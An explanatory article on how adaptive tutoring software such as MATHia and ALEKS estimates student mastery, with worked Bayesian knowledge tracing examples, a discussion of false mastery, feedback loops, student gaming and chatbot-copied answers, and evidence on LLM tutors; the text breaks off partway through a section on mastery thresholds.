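# Adaptive tutors that misjudge mastery: feedback loops, unfair pathways and how to catch them

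## How an adaptive tutor decides that a skill is learned

An adaptive tutor is software that adjusts the choice, number or order of a student's exercises based on the student's performance. Schools and colleges use adaptive tutors to teach subjects such as mathematics, chemistry, programming and languages. As a student answers questions, the program estimates which skills the student has learned and uses that estimate to decide what comes next. Accurate estimates let it spare some students needless exercises and give others the extra practice they need. When an estimate is wrong, the program moves the student ahead too early or holds them back. Because it also uses the wrong estimate to choose later questions, the error affects which evidence could later correct it.

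Two American products show how widely adaptive tutors are used. MATHia (formerly Cognitive Tutor) serves over 700,000 students a year in grades 6 to 12, according to *Learner-Centered Exemplar* (2025), a document from Carnegie Learning, the company that sells it. *MATHia* (2021), a grant record from the US Institute of Education Sciences (IES), put the figure at over 500,000. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than four million students a year use ALEKS, a McGraw Hill product for mathematics, chemistry, statistics and accounting. Most of that paper's authors work for McGraw Hill.

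### What the tutor changes

Adaptation happens at three speeds, which *Targeting Design-Loop Adaptivity*, by Fancsali, Li and colleagues, calls the step loop, the task loop and the design loop. The step loop runs inside a single exercise. A MATHia student solving 65 = 10(x + 6) can request a hint for the current step, and common mistakes trigger immediate feedback. The task loop runs between exercises. After each problem, the software selects another that practises skills the student hasn't mastered, and it stops when none remain. The design loop runs between versions of a course, when its designers study the collected data and rewrite problems or redraw the list of skills.

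Adaptive tutors use mastery estimates mainly in the task loop, to decide how many exercises a student gets. They can also use the same estimates in the step loop, to choose hints. Some newer tutors use a large language model to write their material, and mastery estimates can influence that text too. *Teaching According to Students' Aptitude* (2025) describes one such tutor, which uses a model of what the student has probably forgotten to guide what the language model writes.

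### Skills, prerequisites and mastery learning

A skill is one unit of knowledge that the tutor tracks separately, and designers choose where one skill ends and another begins. *Adaptive Learning is Hard* (Pelánek, 2024) uses adding fractions as an example. Both 2/7 + 4/7 and 5/6 + 8/15 are fraction addition, but only the second requires finding a common denominator, so a designer could track one skill or two. Finer skills usually explain the data better, but they make the exercise pool harder to manage and leave less data for each skill. With a single coarse skill, the tutor may label a student who can do only the easier sum as having mastered both. MATHia's skills are fairly fine. In the 2018–19 school year, it tracked 2,152 skills across 308 workspaces (lesson-sized sets of problems), with a median of six skills per workspace.

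Designers also put skills in order. Recording "A before B" makes A a prerequisite of B, but Pelánek points out that this can mean different things. Students can't solve equations with fractions unless they can add fractions. Knowing the English present tense helps a learner with the past tense but isn't essential. Language courses teach colors before clothes mostly out of habit. A wrong "mastered" label therefore does more harm for some skills than for others. If the tutor wrongly credits a student with adding fractions, the student will have trouble in the next unit, but the same mistake with color words probably won't matter there.

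ALEKS bases its method on prerequisites, using a branch of mathematics called knowledge space theory. *A practical perspective on knowledge space theory* (Cosyn, Uzun and colleagues, 2021) explains how it works. A knowledge state is a set of topics that a student could plausibly have mastered together, so a state that contains compound inequalities will also contain one-step equations. Prerequisites rule out most combinations. For a placement course of 314 topics, about 10²³ states remain out of roughly 10⁹⁴ conceivable sets. An initial assessment places the student in one of these states. ALEKS then computes the "outer fringe", the topics the student could add next, and the student picks one to practise. If the student does well enough, the topic joins the state and the fringe changes.

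Both products are based on mastery learning, in which a student practises a skill until reaching a fixed standard and only then moves on. The standard is the same for everyone, but the amount of practice varies. To apply this principle, the software needs a mastery rule, which determines whether a student may move on from a skill based on their answers or an estimate computed from them. In MATHia, the estimate for every skill in the workspace has to pass a threshold of 0.95.

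MATHia also moves some students on without judging that they have mastered a workspace's skills. Designers set a maximum number of problems for each workspace, and when a student reaches it, the student moves on and the teacher gets an alert. In data on 252,036 students, Fancsali and colleagues found that 4.3% of students in the median workspace reached the maximum before mastering all of its skills. In the worst workspace, 77.7% did. Anyone auditing such a system needs to count these students separately from those the tutor judged to have mastered the skills.

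### Bayesian knowledge tracing, one answer at a time

Knowledge tracing means estimating what a student knows, or will answer correctly, from the sequence of past answers. The best-known method is Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), which dates from the 1990s. *Challenges to Applying Performance Factor Analysis to Existing Learning Systems* (Maier, Baker and Stalzer, 2021) reported that most commercial adaptive systems still used either BKT or a simple rule such as three right answers in a row. The paper attributed BKT's continued use partly to convenience, since the code fits on a page, and partly to how well researchers understand its behavior. MATHia still uses BKT, according to *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026).

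BKT treats a skill as either known or unknown. It needs four numbers for each skill:

- initial knowledge: the probability that a student knows the skill before the first exercise;
- learning (t): the probability that a student who does not know the skill learns it at any one exercise;
- guess (g): the probability of a right answer without the skill;
- slip (s): the probability of a wrong answer with it.

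In the basic version nobody forgets, so a student who has learned a skill keeps it.

Let p be the current probability that the student knows the skill. Each answer changes p in two steps. The first applies Bayes' rule, which weighs how likely the answer would be from a student who knows the skill against how likely it would be from one who does not:

After a right answer: p′ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

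After a wrong answer: p′ = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

The learning step then allows for the possibility that the exercise itself taught the student something:

New p = p′ + (1 − p′)t

Pelánek, in *Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, Logistic Models, and Beyond*, a survey of these methods, gives the same formulas in slightly different notation.

Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, fitted BKT to 200 simulated students who learned at different speeds and did 20 exercises each. The fitted probabilities were 0.071 for initial knowledge, 0.096 for learning, 0.209 for a guess and 0.203 for a slip. Suppose a new student gets the first exercise right. The chance of knowing the skill and answering correctly is 0.071 × 0.797, or 0.057. The chance of not knowing it and guessing correctly is 0.929 × 0.209, or 0.194. The total chance of a correct answer is 0.251, so p′ is 0.057 / 0.251,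 or 0.226. The learning step adds 9.6% of the remaining 0.774, which raises the estimate to 0.300.

| Answer | Estimate before | After Bayes' rule | After the learning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, right | 0.071 | 0.226 | 0.300 |
| 2nd, right | 0.300 | 0.620 | 0.657 |
| 3rd, right | 0.657 | 0.880 | 0.891 |
| 4th, right | 0.891 | 0.969 | 0.972 |
| *or* 4th, wrong | 0.891 | 0.677 | 0.708 |
| 5th, right | 0.708 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
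| 6th, right | 0.912 | 0.975 | 0.978 |

Four right answers in a row raise the estimate above 0.95, and the tutor labels the skill mastered. If the fourth answer is wrong, the estimate drops from 0.891 to 0.708. A right answer on the fifth exercise leaves it just below the threshold, so the student must also get the sixth right. The earlier right answers still count, because the student needs only two more after the mistake, while a student starting from 0.071 would need four.

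When the estimate is low, the learning step can leave it higher after a mistake than before. If this student gets the first exercise wrong, Bayes' rule cuts the estimate from 0.071 to 0.019, but the learning step then raises it to 0.113. This follows from the parameters, under which almost one in ten students who lack the skill learns it at each exercise. Still, a student or teacher watching a progress bar, such as the "skillometer" MATHia shows students, would expect it to fall after a mistake.

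BKT can also predict the student's next answer. The chance of a correct answer is p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g. With the estimate p at 0.972, the student is 97% likely to know the skill but 78% likely to answer the next question correctly, and the gap comes almost entirely from slips.

### Other rules, and what their numbers mean

A streak rule lets the student leave a skill after a fixed number of right answers in a row, often three, without estimating the probability that the student has learned it. The student in the table would have left after the third exercise, when BKT's estimate was still 0.891. A streak rule also ignores everything before the streak, so it treats a student who gets three right immediately the same as one who gets three right after thirty failures. That history can help predict later mistakes. Doroudi and Brunskill cite an analysis by the learning platform Khan Academy of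 students with ten right answers in a row. Those who had needed more problems to get there were more likely to miss the next question than those who had managed it straight away.

The additive factor model drops the idea that a skill is either known or unknown. Here learning is gradual, and the model gives the probability of a right answer at the i-th exercise:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β + γi))

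θ is the student's ability, β the difficulty of the skill, and γ the learning rate, meaning how much each exercise helps. With θ at −2, β at 0 and γ at 0.1, the chance of a right answer is 0.13 at the first exercise, 0.50 at the twentieth and 0.95 at the fiftieth. The exercise count i rises by one whether the student was right or wrong, so the student's own answers enter only through θ, which the tutor has to keep re-estimating as they come in. A close relative, performance factors analysis, counts past right and wrong answers separately and gives each its own weight. Researchers have mostly used the additive factor model to study learning curves after the fact. To turn it into a mastery rule, a designer has to choose a level of accuracy and declare that good enough.

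Next-answer models, usually neural networks, use a student's whole history to predict whether the next answer will be right. They start from few assumptions about how learning works and learn patterns from large data sets. The first well-known one, deep knowledge tracing, appeared in 2015. *Tracing Mathematical Proficiency Through Problem-Solving Processes* (2025) groups its successors by design: some add a memory for each concept, some link related questions in a graph, and others use attention, which gives more weight to the most informative past answers. The paper also says that knowledge-tracing models remain sensitive to noisy answers such as slips. These models often predict very well, but Maier and colleagues point to research in which deep knowledge tracing sometimes lowered its prediction after a right answer, and its predictions swung widely from one action to the next. If a tutor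 judges mastery by a threshold on these predictions, a student could fall back below it by answering correctly.

An estimate of 0.95 can mean different things in different models. In BKT it is the probability that the student knows the skill, while in the additive factor model or a neural network it is the probability of a right answer. Using a threshold from one kind of model in the other can therefore cause serious errors. With the parameters in the example, even a student who certainly knows the skill answers correctly only 79.7% of the time, so a student could never pass a rule that required a 95% chance of a right answer. Pelánek points out that the meaning can also depend on the skill. An estimate of 0.8 for adding fractions most naturally means an 80% chance that the student can do it, while 0.8 for vegetable vocabulary more naturally means that the student knows 80% of the words.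 For many real skills, the sensible interpretation is somewhere in between.

Nobody can observe what a student knows, so these numbers can't be checked directly. Developers usually judge a model by how well it predicts the student's next answer. Maier and colleagues mention a rival view, that knowledge tracing should estimate the kind of knowledge that improves performance outside the tutor. A model can meet one of these aims without meeting the other, so predicting the next answer better than other models does not show that its mastery labels are right.

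### Two ways for the label to be wrong

The tutor can label a skill mastered when the student has not learned it (false mastery), or keep it labelled unmastered after the student has learned it (missed mastery).

The student with four right answers could be a case of false mastery, because an estimate of 0.972 leaves a probability of 0.028 that the student guessed all four and still does not know the skill. Even when every parameter is correct, about one in 36 students with this record will not know the skill. The share can be larger when a parameter is wrong. Suppose the exercises are true/false questions, so a student without the skill is right half the time, but the tutor still uses a guess of 0.209. Four right answers would then justify an estimate of only 0.66. The tutor would still compute 0.972, and a third of the students who left with this record would not have learned the skill.

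A model that doesn't match how people learn can do similar damage. Doroudi and Brunskill simulated students who improve gradually, as in the additive factor model, and used BKT to determine when they had mastered the skill. When BKT declared mastery, the students' average chance of answering correctly was between 45% and 60%, depending on how fast they learned.

The tutor can miss mastery even when a student makes no mistakes. If a student knew the skill before opening the program, the estimate still starts at 0.071 and takes at least four exercises to pass 0.95. All of those exercises are over-practice, meaning practice on a skill the student has already learned. A slip on the fourth exercise raises the minimum to six. With a slip rate of 0.203, the chance of at least one slip in four answers is about 60%, so most students who already know this skill will need more than four exercises.

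A tutor that applies one mastery rule to everyone will move some students on too early and give others too much practice. When Doroudi and Brunskill ran BKT with these parameters on 10,000 simulated students, half of them slow learners and half fast, about 2.9% left without having learned the skill, nearly all of them slow learners. The students who did learn it then did about five unnecessary exercises each. Raising the threshold would reduce the number who leave too early but increase the number of unnecessary exercises. Only a simulation can give such exact counts, because the researcher knows exactly when each simulated student learned the skill. In a real course, the closest substitute is a probe, which is an unaided question on a skill asked some time after the tutor has labelled it mastered.

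### A wrong estimate, a feedback loop and drift

A wrong label in a tutor's records can have three different causes, each of which needs a different repair. People often conclude too quickly that the model is biased or out of date, when it may be neither.

The simplest error is a single wrong estimate, such as when a student guesses four times and gets lucky. Suppose the model gives 100 students a 0.97 probability of knowing a skill. If 97 of them do know it, the model is working correctly, even though it is wrong about the other three. Statisticians call this match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies calibration. Refitting the model, which means estimating its parameters again from new data, will not remove these errors. Collecting more evidence per student would reduce them, but students would have to do more exercises.

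The tutor's estimates determine which data it collects, and those data then shape the estimates or seem to confirm them, creating a feedback loop. A student with missed mastery keeps getting exercises on the skill and answers most of them correctly, which corrects the label. A student with false mastery gets no more of those exercises, so the record for that skill ends with four right answers and looks just like the record of someone who learned it. The mistake stays hidden unless the tutor later tests the skill again. ALEKS does this by counting a topic as learned only provisionally. After a certain amount of work or time, the student takes a progress assessment, and ALEKS uses the results to update the knowledge state.

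Feedback loops can also involve many students at once. Pelánek describes one from the Czech platform, whose mastery rule took into account how long an exercise normally takes. On some skills, a number of students were guessing rapidly. Their quick answers lowered the time estimates, so the rule gave less credit for each exercise and everyone moved towards mastery more slowly. Students grew frustrated and guessed even more. Eventually, rapid guesses made up nearly half of all attempts on some skills, and students could not reach mastery in a reasonable time. The developers fixed the problem fairly easily by adding a detector for rapid guessing and making the time estimates more stable, but the loop had been hard to find because each piece of the software was working as designed.

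Companies tend to present this feedback loop as a strength. In its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026), McGraw Hill tells investors that its platforms "create a continuous data flywheel", in which student interactions improve its AI models and better models attract more use. That may well happen, but in the Czech case the same kind of loop made the problem worse. Collecting more data would not have helped, because the rapid guesses were concentrated in particular skills and did not average out as random noise would.

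Drift is a change over time in how well the tutor's estimates match what students know. It can happen without a feedback loop, because the students or the tools they can use may change while the model stays the same.

The spread of AI chatbots is a likely cause. Rismanchian and colleagues compared text-based word problems in ALEKS, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that require work inside the program. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. Response times on word problems also fell in the placement test, but this drop disappeared when someone supervised the test. On randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with a wide margin of error (2% to 44%).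 In unsupervised tests, those odds rose by 85%.

The study did not measure whether ALEKS's own mastery estimates became less accurate, so it does not demonstrate drift, but it does show how drift could start. If a student without the skill can now get the right answer from a chatbot, the true guess rate has risen. A tutor that keeps using the old rate will overestimate mastery, as in the true/false example, where it computed 0.972 although the evidence supported a much lower value. A feedback loop can also cause drift if the tutor's own rule changes how students behave, as happened on the Czech platform when slow progress frustrated students into guessing more.

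## Deciding which answers count as evidence

Before an adaptive tutor can update its estimate of a student's mastery, it has to turn what the student did into a series of right and wrong answers. The log also records events such as hint requests, second tries and long pauses. Designers decide which count as right, which count as wrong and which the tutor ignores.

The models described above all assume that a right answer comes from the student's own knowledge, apart from lucky guesses at a fixed rate, which was 0.209 in the worked example. At that rate, a student who lacks the skill and doesn't learn it along the way has a 0.209⁴ chance of four right answers in a row, or about 0.2%. If outside help raises that student's chance of a right answer to 0.6, the chance of four in a row becomes 0.6⁴, or 13%. The tutor's formula stays the same, so, as in the true/false example, it still estimates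 mastery at 0.972. At a guess rate of 0.6, four right answers justify an estimate of only 0.54.

Several ordinary events break the assumption, and each has its own usual treatment:

| Event | Usual coding | Cost of that coding | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint request | Wrong answer | Holds back students who learned from the hint | Requests a second or less apart, then an instant right answer |
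| Second or third try | Ignored; only the first try counts | A typing error counts in full | Several answers within seconds, often in the order of the options |
| Rapid guess | Ignored or discounted below a time limit | Fluent students lose credit for quick answers | Answers in under three to five seconds, with many errors |
| Near-identical exercises | Each counts as separate evidence | False mastery from a memorized procedure | Accuracy drops when the wording or layout changes |
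| Answer from a chatbot | Right answer | False mastery | Less time on problems that students can paste; lower accuracy under supervision |
| Careless slip | Wrong answer, with one slip rate per skill | Over-practice | A lone error among right answers |

### Hints and second tries

Many tutors offer a sequence of hints that ends with a "bottom-out hint", which gives the answer. A right answer after that hint shows only that the student can copy. Later tries can also mislead, because a student who clicks through all the options on a four-option question will always reach the right one. Counting the last try would make the guess rate 1, while counting the first keeps it at about 0.25.

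How a tutor scores a hint request can change how much practice a student gets. Suppose the student whose estimate stood at 0.891 after three right answers starts the fourth exercise by asking for a hint. If the tutor counts this as wrong, the estimate falls to 0.708 and the student needs two more right answers. If it ignores the response and applies only the learning step, the estimate rises to 0.902 and one more right answer is enough. If it counts the answer after the hint as right, the student needs no more practice.

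Counting hints as wrong answers penalizes students for using help they can learn from. In an experiment with 274 people, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reported learning gains of 17% with hints written by ChatGPT and 1.85% with no help. Ignoring the hinted exercise and asking another question without help seems a better compromise, since it neither punishes the student for asking nor credits a copied answer.

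Heavy use of bottom-out hints is a warning sign, though a weak one. *Decision Tree Modeling of Wheel-Spinning and Productive Persistence in Skill Builders* (Kai, Heffernan and colleagues, 2018) examined 8,948 cases in which a student had done at least ten problems on a skill in ASSISTments, a free mathematics platform whose mastery rule is three right answers in a row. In 77% of these cases, the student either never reached mastery or later failed a single-question test. The share was 89% in cases where the student had used more than one bottom-out hint in eight problems but had managed at least one problem without any hint.

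Their full detector combined 15 features of students' behavior and had an AUC of 0.68, or 0.64 on students whose data it had not seen. AUC here is the probability that the detector ranks a random unsuccessful case above a random successful one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores may be high enough to prompt a teacher to look, but they are too low to justify overruling a mastery label automatically.

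### Gaming the system

Researchers call it "gaming the system" when students get through exercises by exploiting the software, for instance by guessing systematically or clicking through hints. To build a detector, they usually start by having people read short stretches of the log and judge whether the student was gaming. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, cut the logs of ten students using a chemistry tutor into 117 clips of eight actions each. Two coders agreed closely (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) and marked 33% of the clips as gaming. A detector either applies hand-written rules to such data or learns from the labels which patterns of timing, errors and hint use go with gaming.

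These detectors can work well in the settings where they were trained, but *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes getting consistent results on new samples as an unsolved problem. One reason is that gaming depends heavily on the lesson. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found interface features, such as abstract hints or a confusing toolbar, accounted for up to 56% of the variation in gaming, over five times as much as student traits such as interest in mathematics. When a detector flags half a class on one lesson, the lesson is therefore the first thing to check.

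Gaming also doesn't always mean that a student has stopped thinking. The ten chemistry students thought aloud as they worked, and during gaming they often talked at greater length and noticed more of their errors, but planned less. With only ten students, this result is only suggestive, but it is a reason to treat a flagged answer as weak evidence about the skill rather than as proof that the student knows nothing.

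Liu and colleagues also tried to measure how much gaming damages the models. They altered real logs from two mathematics tutors, trained three kinds of model on them (BKT, the additive factor model and deep knowledge tracing), and tested the models on unaltered data. To imitate random guessing, they changed right answers to wrong ones in 5%, 25% or 50% of the data. This cut AUC by 15.2% on average, and by 28% in the worst case they highlight. Imitating hint abuse cut it by only 1.8% on the one data set that had hints, and imitating students who try answers systematically made almost no difference.

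The small figures offer limited reassurance, because the researchers did not check whether mastery labels became wrong. They point out that BKT can absorb systematic guessing into its guess and slip rates, which keeps predictions good while hiding the problem. The random-guessing test also only turned right answers into wrong ones, so it imitates missed mastery but not the false mastery that lucky guesses produce. The models received only the student, the skill and whether the answer was right, so they gave a one-second guess the same weight as an answer that took a minute of work.

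The simplest remedy is to set a minimum time for an answer to count as evidence. Liu and colleagues cite research linking answers in under five seconds to guessing, or under three seconds when a problem needs little reading. No single minimum suits every skill, though. A student who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can type it in two seconds, so designers need to set the minimum for each skill from the times of students who clearly know it.

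### Exercises that are nearly the same

A correct procedure and a faulty shortcut can give the same answers for a long time. Suppose a tutor sets x + 5 = 12, then x + 3 = 9, then x + 4 = 11. A student who has learned only to subtract the smaller number from the larger will get all three right, but will answer 7 to x − 5 = 12, where the correct answer is 17.

BKT assumes that a student's answers are independent of one another, given whether the student knows the skill. This assumption fails when exercises differ only in their numbers, because whatever produced the first right answer will probably produce the next. In the extreme case, three right answers provide no more evidence than one. The tutor in the worked example would then compute a mastery probability of 0.891 after three right answers, when the evidence supported only the 0.300 it had after the first.

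The problems in ASSISTments come from templates that keep the same story but change the values, and one problem set may use more than one template. A designer can require right answers on at least two templates before a student leaves a skill. This means writing more exercises, and some students will need longer to finish. Auditors can check whether success on one template carries over to the next by comparing accuracy on the last exercise of the first with accuracy on the first exercise of the second.

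### Answers from a chatbot

When a student copies an answer from a chatbot, the tutor logs a correct first attempt with no hint, so the usual coding rules don't filter it out. Rismanchian and colleagues could detect the pattern in ALEKS only across many students, by comparing word problems with graph problems. They found a relative drop in learning time of 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students, but no detectable change in Grade 5. They warn that ALEKS and similar tutors may now give students credit for mastery they don't have.

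Their method doesn't identify which of a particular student's answers to discount, and asking students whether they used AI may not help. Rismanchian and colleagues summarize an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those with clear signs of AI use denied it. Typing patterns offer another clue, and *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) used a keystroke check to exclude ten people from an online experiment that kept 400. Even a reliable check wouldn't show how the student used the chatbot. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites survey results in which 54% of science and engineering students used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers.

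Designers can instead give more weight to answers from supervised sessions, or use problems that students can't easily paste into a chatbot. Supervision costs money, and Rismanchian and colleagues expect that burden to fall hardest on poorly funded schools. They also warn that problems that resist AI today may not do so for long, because newer systems can read images and operate a browser.

### Careless slips

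Wrong answers can mislead too. Students mistype, rush or lose their place, and some misread the question because their reading is weak, not their mathematics. BKT's slip rate allows for such errors, but it is the same for every student at every moment.

A more exact method judges each error separately. The contextual slip model, which builds on BKT, estimates the chance that an error was a slip, meaning that the student already knew the skill. It uses the mastery estimate from before the error and the student's next two answers on the same skill. Suppose a student gets the fourth exercise wrong when the estimate is 0.891. With the parameters of the worked example, the chance of a slip is 0.98 if the next two answers are right and 0.39 if both are wrong.

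This judgement comes two questions late, and it cannot be made for the last two questions on a skill. Developers get around the delay by training a second model to reproduce the judgements from behavior observed at the time, such as how quickly the student answered. The method also works poorly when questions involve several skills at once.

*Carelessness Detection using Performance Factor Analysis* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative that avoids this last problem. The model first predicts whether an answer will be right from the student's past successes and failures. It then adds 17 features of the student's behavior and treats an error as careless if those features help explain it. The researchers ran both methods on 4,880 errors by middle-school students playing a game about decimals.

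The contextual slip model and the new model gave almost the same average chance of carelessness, 0.47, but they differed on which errors were careless, and their estimates had a correlation of −0.21. After allowing for final knowledge, students with more errors classed as careless by the contextual slip model scored higher on a later test, while those with more classed as careless by the new model scored lower. Students who gamed the system had lower estimates of carelessness under the contextual slip model and higher estimates under the new one.

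The most likely explanation is that the methods measure different things. One finds errors by students who seem to know the skill, and the other finds hurried errors by anyone. A tutor has reason to discount only the first kind. But the contextual slip model starts from BKT's estimate, so if that estimate is too high, a real gap in knowledge will look like carelessness, and discounting the error would leave the wrong estimate in place. The researchers had no independent record of which errors were careless, so their results can't show which method is more accurate. For now, when a tutor suspects a slip, asking one more question is better than discarding the error.

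### How tutors built on language models judge knowledge

In a tutor built on a large language model, much of the evidence is in the conversation. The review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) describes several ways to extract it. Some systems have a language model mark which skills came up in each exchange and whether the student got them right, then use those marks for knowledge tracing. Others keep a profile of the student across exchanges or add a diagnosis to the model's instructions.

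A right answer in conversation can be hard to interpret because tutors ask easier questions when a student is stuck. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026) argues that estimates of mastery must therefore account for each question's difficulty. In one conversation from the experiment by Asher and colleagues, a participant could not write an equation for a fence with a gate, so the tutor asked for the perimeter of a plain rectangle. The participant's right answer is evidence that they can find a perimeter, but it gives little evidence of whether they can include a gate in the equation.

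The language models tested so far have been unreliable at estimating what students know. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with deep knowledge tracing at predicting students' next answers. Deep knowledge tracing reached an AUC of 0.83, and the language model's was still 6% lower after nearly 198 hours of extra training on the task. The language model's estimates of mastery also sometimes moved in the wrong direction after an answer. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) also found language models overconfident when they modelled how novices work through chemistry problems.

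*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five smaller models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks that included deciding whether a student's reply contained a mistake. On a data set with both right and wrong replies, the models did worse when they saw the whole conversation than when they saw only the last reply. They judged 80% of replies to be wrong, up from 56%, and recognized 20% of the right replies, down from 44%. A tutor relying on such judgements would often fail to recognize that a student had mastered the material.

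The same researchers then had the models tutor students simulated by another language model. Telling the tutor the student's actual misconception, or deliberately telling it a wrong one, made little difference to the results. If that holds for larger models and real students, a better estimate of what a student knows won't help much unless developers also make sure the tutor uses it.

Measured success depended even more on the scoring. After each conversation, the simulated student tried a new problem. A program that looked for the exact answer counted 42.1% of these attempts as successful, while a language model that also accepted paraphrases and sound reasoning counted 81.3%. Four language-model judges gave similar scores and mostly agreed with human raters, so the strict program probably missed real successes. A buyer who sees "81% success" in a brochure still needs to ask who or what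 scored the attempts and whether the students were real.

*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) recommends using an ordinary program to judge whether an answer is correct, for example by running a student's code against tests in a coding exercise. This removes one source of error, but it doesn't show how much of a correct answer came from the tutor. Evaluations often don't address that question either. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) notes that the evaluation of LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, relied on experts' opinions of its teaching and did not directly test whether it could estimate what a student knows.

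### What students could do without the help

The clearest evidence comes from trials that gave students help during practice and then took it away. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one such trial, with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in fall 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they took an exam on closely matching problems without books or laptops. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with textbooks and notes, with a plain GPT-4 chat window, or with a version that had the solutions and was instructed to give hints and withhold answers.

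Adding the estimated effects to the textbook group's average gives these scores, out of 1:

| Practice condition | Practice score, with help | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| Plain GPT-4 chat | 0.421 | 0.267 |
| GPT-4 with hints and safeguards | 0.645 | 0.317 |

The plain chat raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. Students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?" The safeguarded version raised practice scores by 127%, and its exam scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of the textbook group. The safeguards largely prevented the harm to learning, but they made practice scores an even worse guide to what students knew. An adaptive tutor that treated those scores as a measure of mastery would have placed the safeguarded group far ahead of the textbook group, even though the two groups knew about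 as much.

The students misjudged their learning as well. Those who used the plain chat did not think they had learned less, and those who used the safeguarded version overestimated how well they had done on the exam. Asking students whether they feel ready to move on is therefore a poor check on the mastery label.

GPT-4 answered only 51% of these practice problems correctly when asked for the answer. Current models are far better at mathematics, so a copied answer is now more likely to be right.

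Getting help can improve students' later performance without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Students with access to AI scored higher on unaided tests immediately afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The gains lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. A rule that discarded all work done with AI would therefore discard evidence of some real learning.

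Results from schools are more modest. Asher and colleagues summarize a two-year randomized trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. The tutor raised standardized test scores slightly, by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. Students consulted it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British classroom trial of LearnLM in which human tutors checked the model's messages before students saw them. It reports immediate successes but notes that measuring lasting effects on learning will take a different approach.

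Asher and colleagues' own experiment, from November 2026, comes closest to measuring how strongly a helped answer indicates mastery. They recruited 400 American adults who could not yet write an equation for a simple fencing problem. After each of three practice problems, participants got the correct answer, a general explanation, an explanation of their own error, or a conversation with a language-model tutor that asked guiding questions and gave the answer only after six replies. They all took an unaided test immediately after practice.

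The conversation group got 31% of the problems right on the first try. The tutor helped them correct 64% of their errors, so they had solved 75% by the end of the conversations. On the unaided test, they earned 54% of the points on harder versions of the practice problems. Their score was 0.24 standard deviations above that of the groups that read explanations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). They did no better than the reading groups on the two questions that went beyond the practised material, and they had spent nearly twice as long practising.

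Within this group, each problem solved on the first try was associated with a test score 0.70 standard deviations higher than an error left uncorrected. For each error corrected with help, the difference was 0.41, a little under 60% as large. The comparison involves only 99 people, and those who could correct their errors may have been stronger students to begin with, so the 60% figure shouldn't be used as a general scoring rule. But it suggests that helped answers should count as neither fully right nor wrong. Until someone measures the right weight for a particular tutor, its designers can record the first try and the help separately, and have the tutor ask one more question without help before it labels the skill mastered.

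## Setting the point at which a student moves on

After deciding which answers count, designers have to decide how many are enough. For a student who makes no mistakes, the BKT parameters from the worked example show how a higher threshold trades false mastery for over-practice:

| Threshold | Right answers in a row needed | Chance that a student with this record lacks the skill | Chance that a student who knows the skill slips along the way |
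|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.65 | 2 | 34% | 36% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 3 | 11% | 49% |
| 0.90 or 0.95 | 4 | 3% | 60% |
| 0.98 or 0.99 | 5 | 0.7% | 68% |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 makes no difference to this student, because the fourth right answer takes the estimate from 0.891 to 0.972. Each extra exercise also prevents less false mastery than the one before. The third cuts the rate from 34% to 11%, but the fifth, which every student has to do, cuts it only from 3% to 0.7%.

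A threshold also implies a judgement about how much worse false mastery is than unneeded practice. Suppose a case of false mastery does harm L and an unneeded exercise does harm c. If the estimated probability of mastery is p, letting the student move on has an expected harm of (1 − p)L, and setting another exercise has an expected harm of pc. These are equal when p = L / (L + c), so a threshold of 0.95 implies that false mastery is 19 times as bad as one unneeded exercise. At 0.80 the ratio is 4, and at 0.98 it is 49. The true ratios are higher, because this calculation assumes that a single extra exercise would repair the gap. A designer might well choose 0.98 for adding fractions, which later units depend on, and 0.80 for color words.

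### How much a student knows and how sure the tutor is

Suppose two students have each answered 80% of their questions correctly, the first 80 of 100 and the second 4 of 5. The tutor can be fairly sure that the first performs at about that level, but the second could be much better or much worse. In *Conceptual Issues in Mastery Criteria*, Pelánek argues that common mastery rules combine the degree of knowledge and the certainty of the estimate into one number.

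He proposes a rule with two thresholds. A student may leave a skill when

P(level of knowledge ≥ required level) ≥ required certainty

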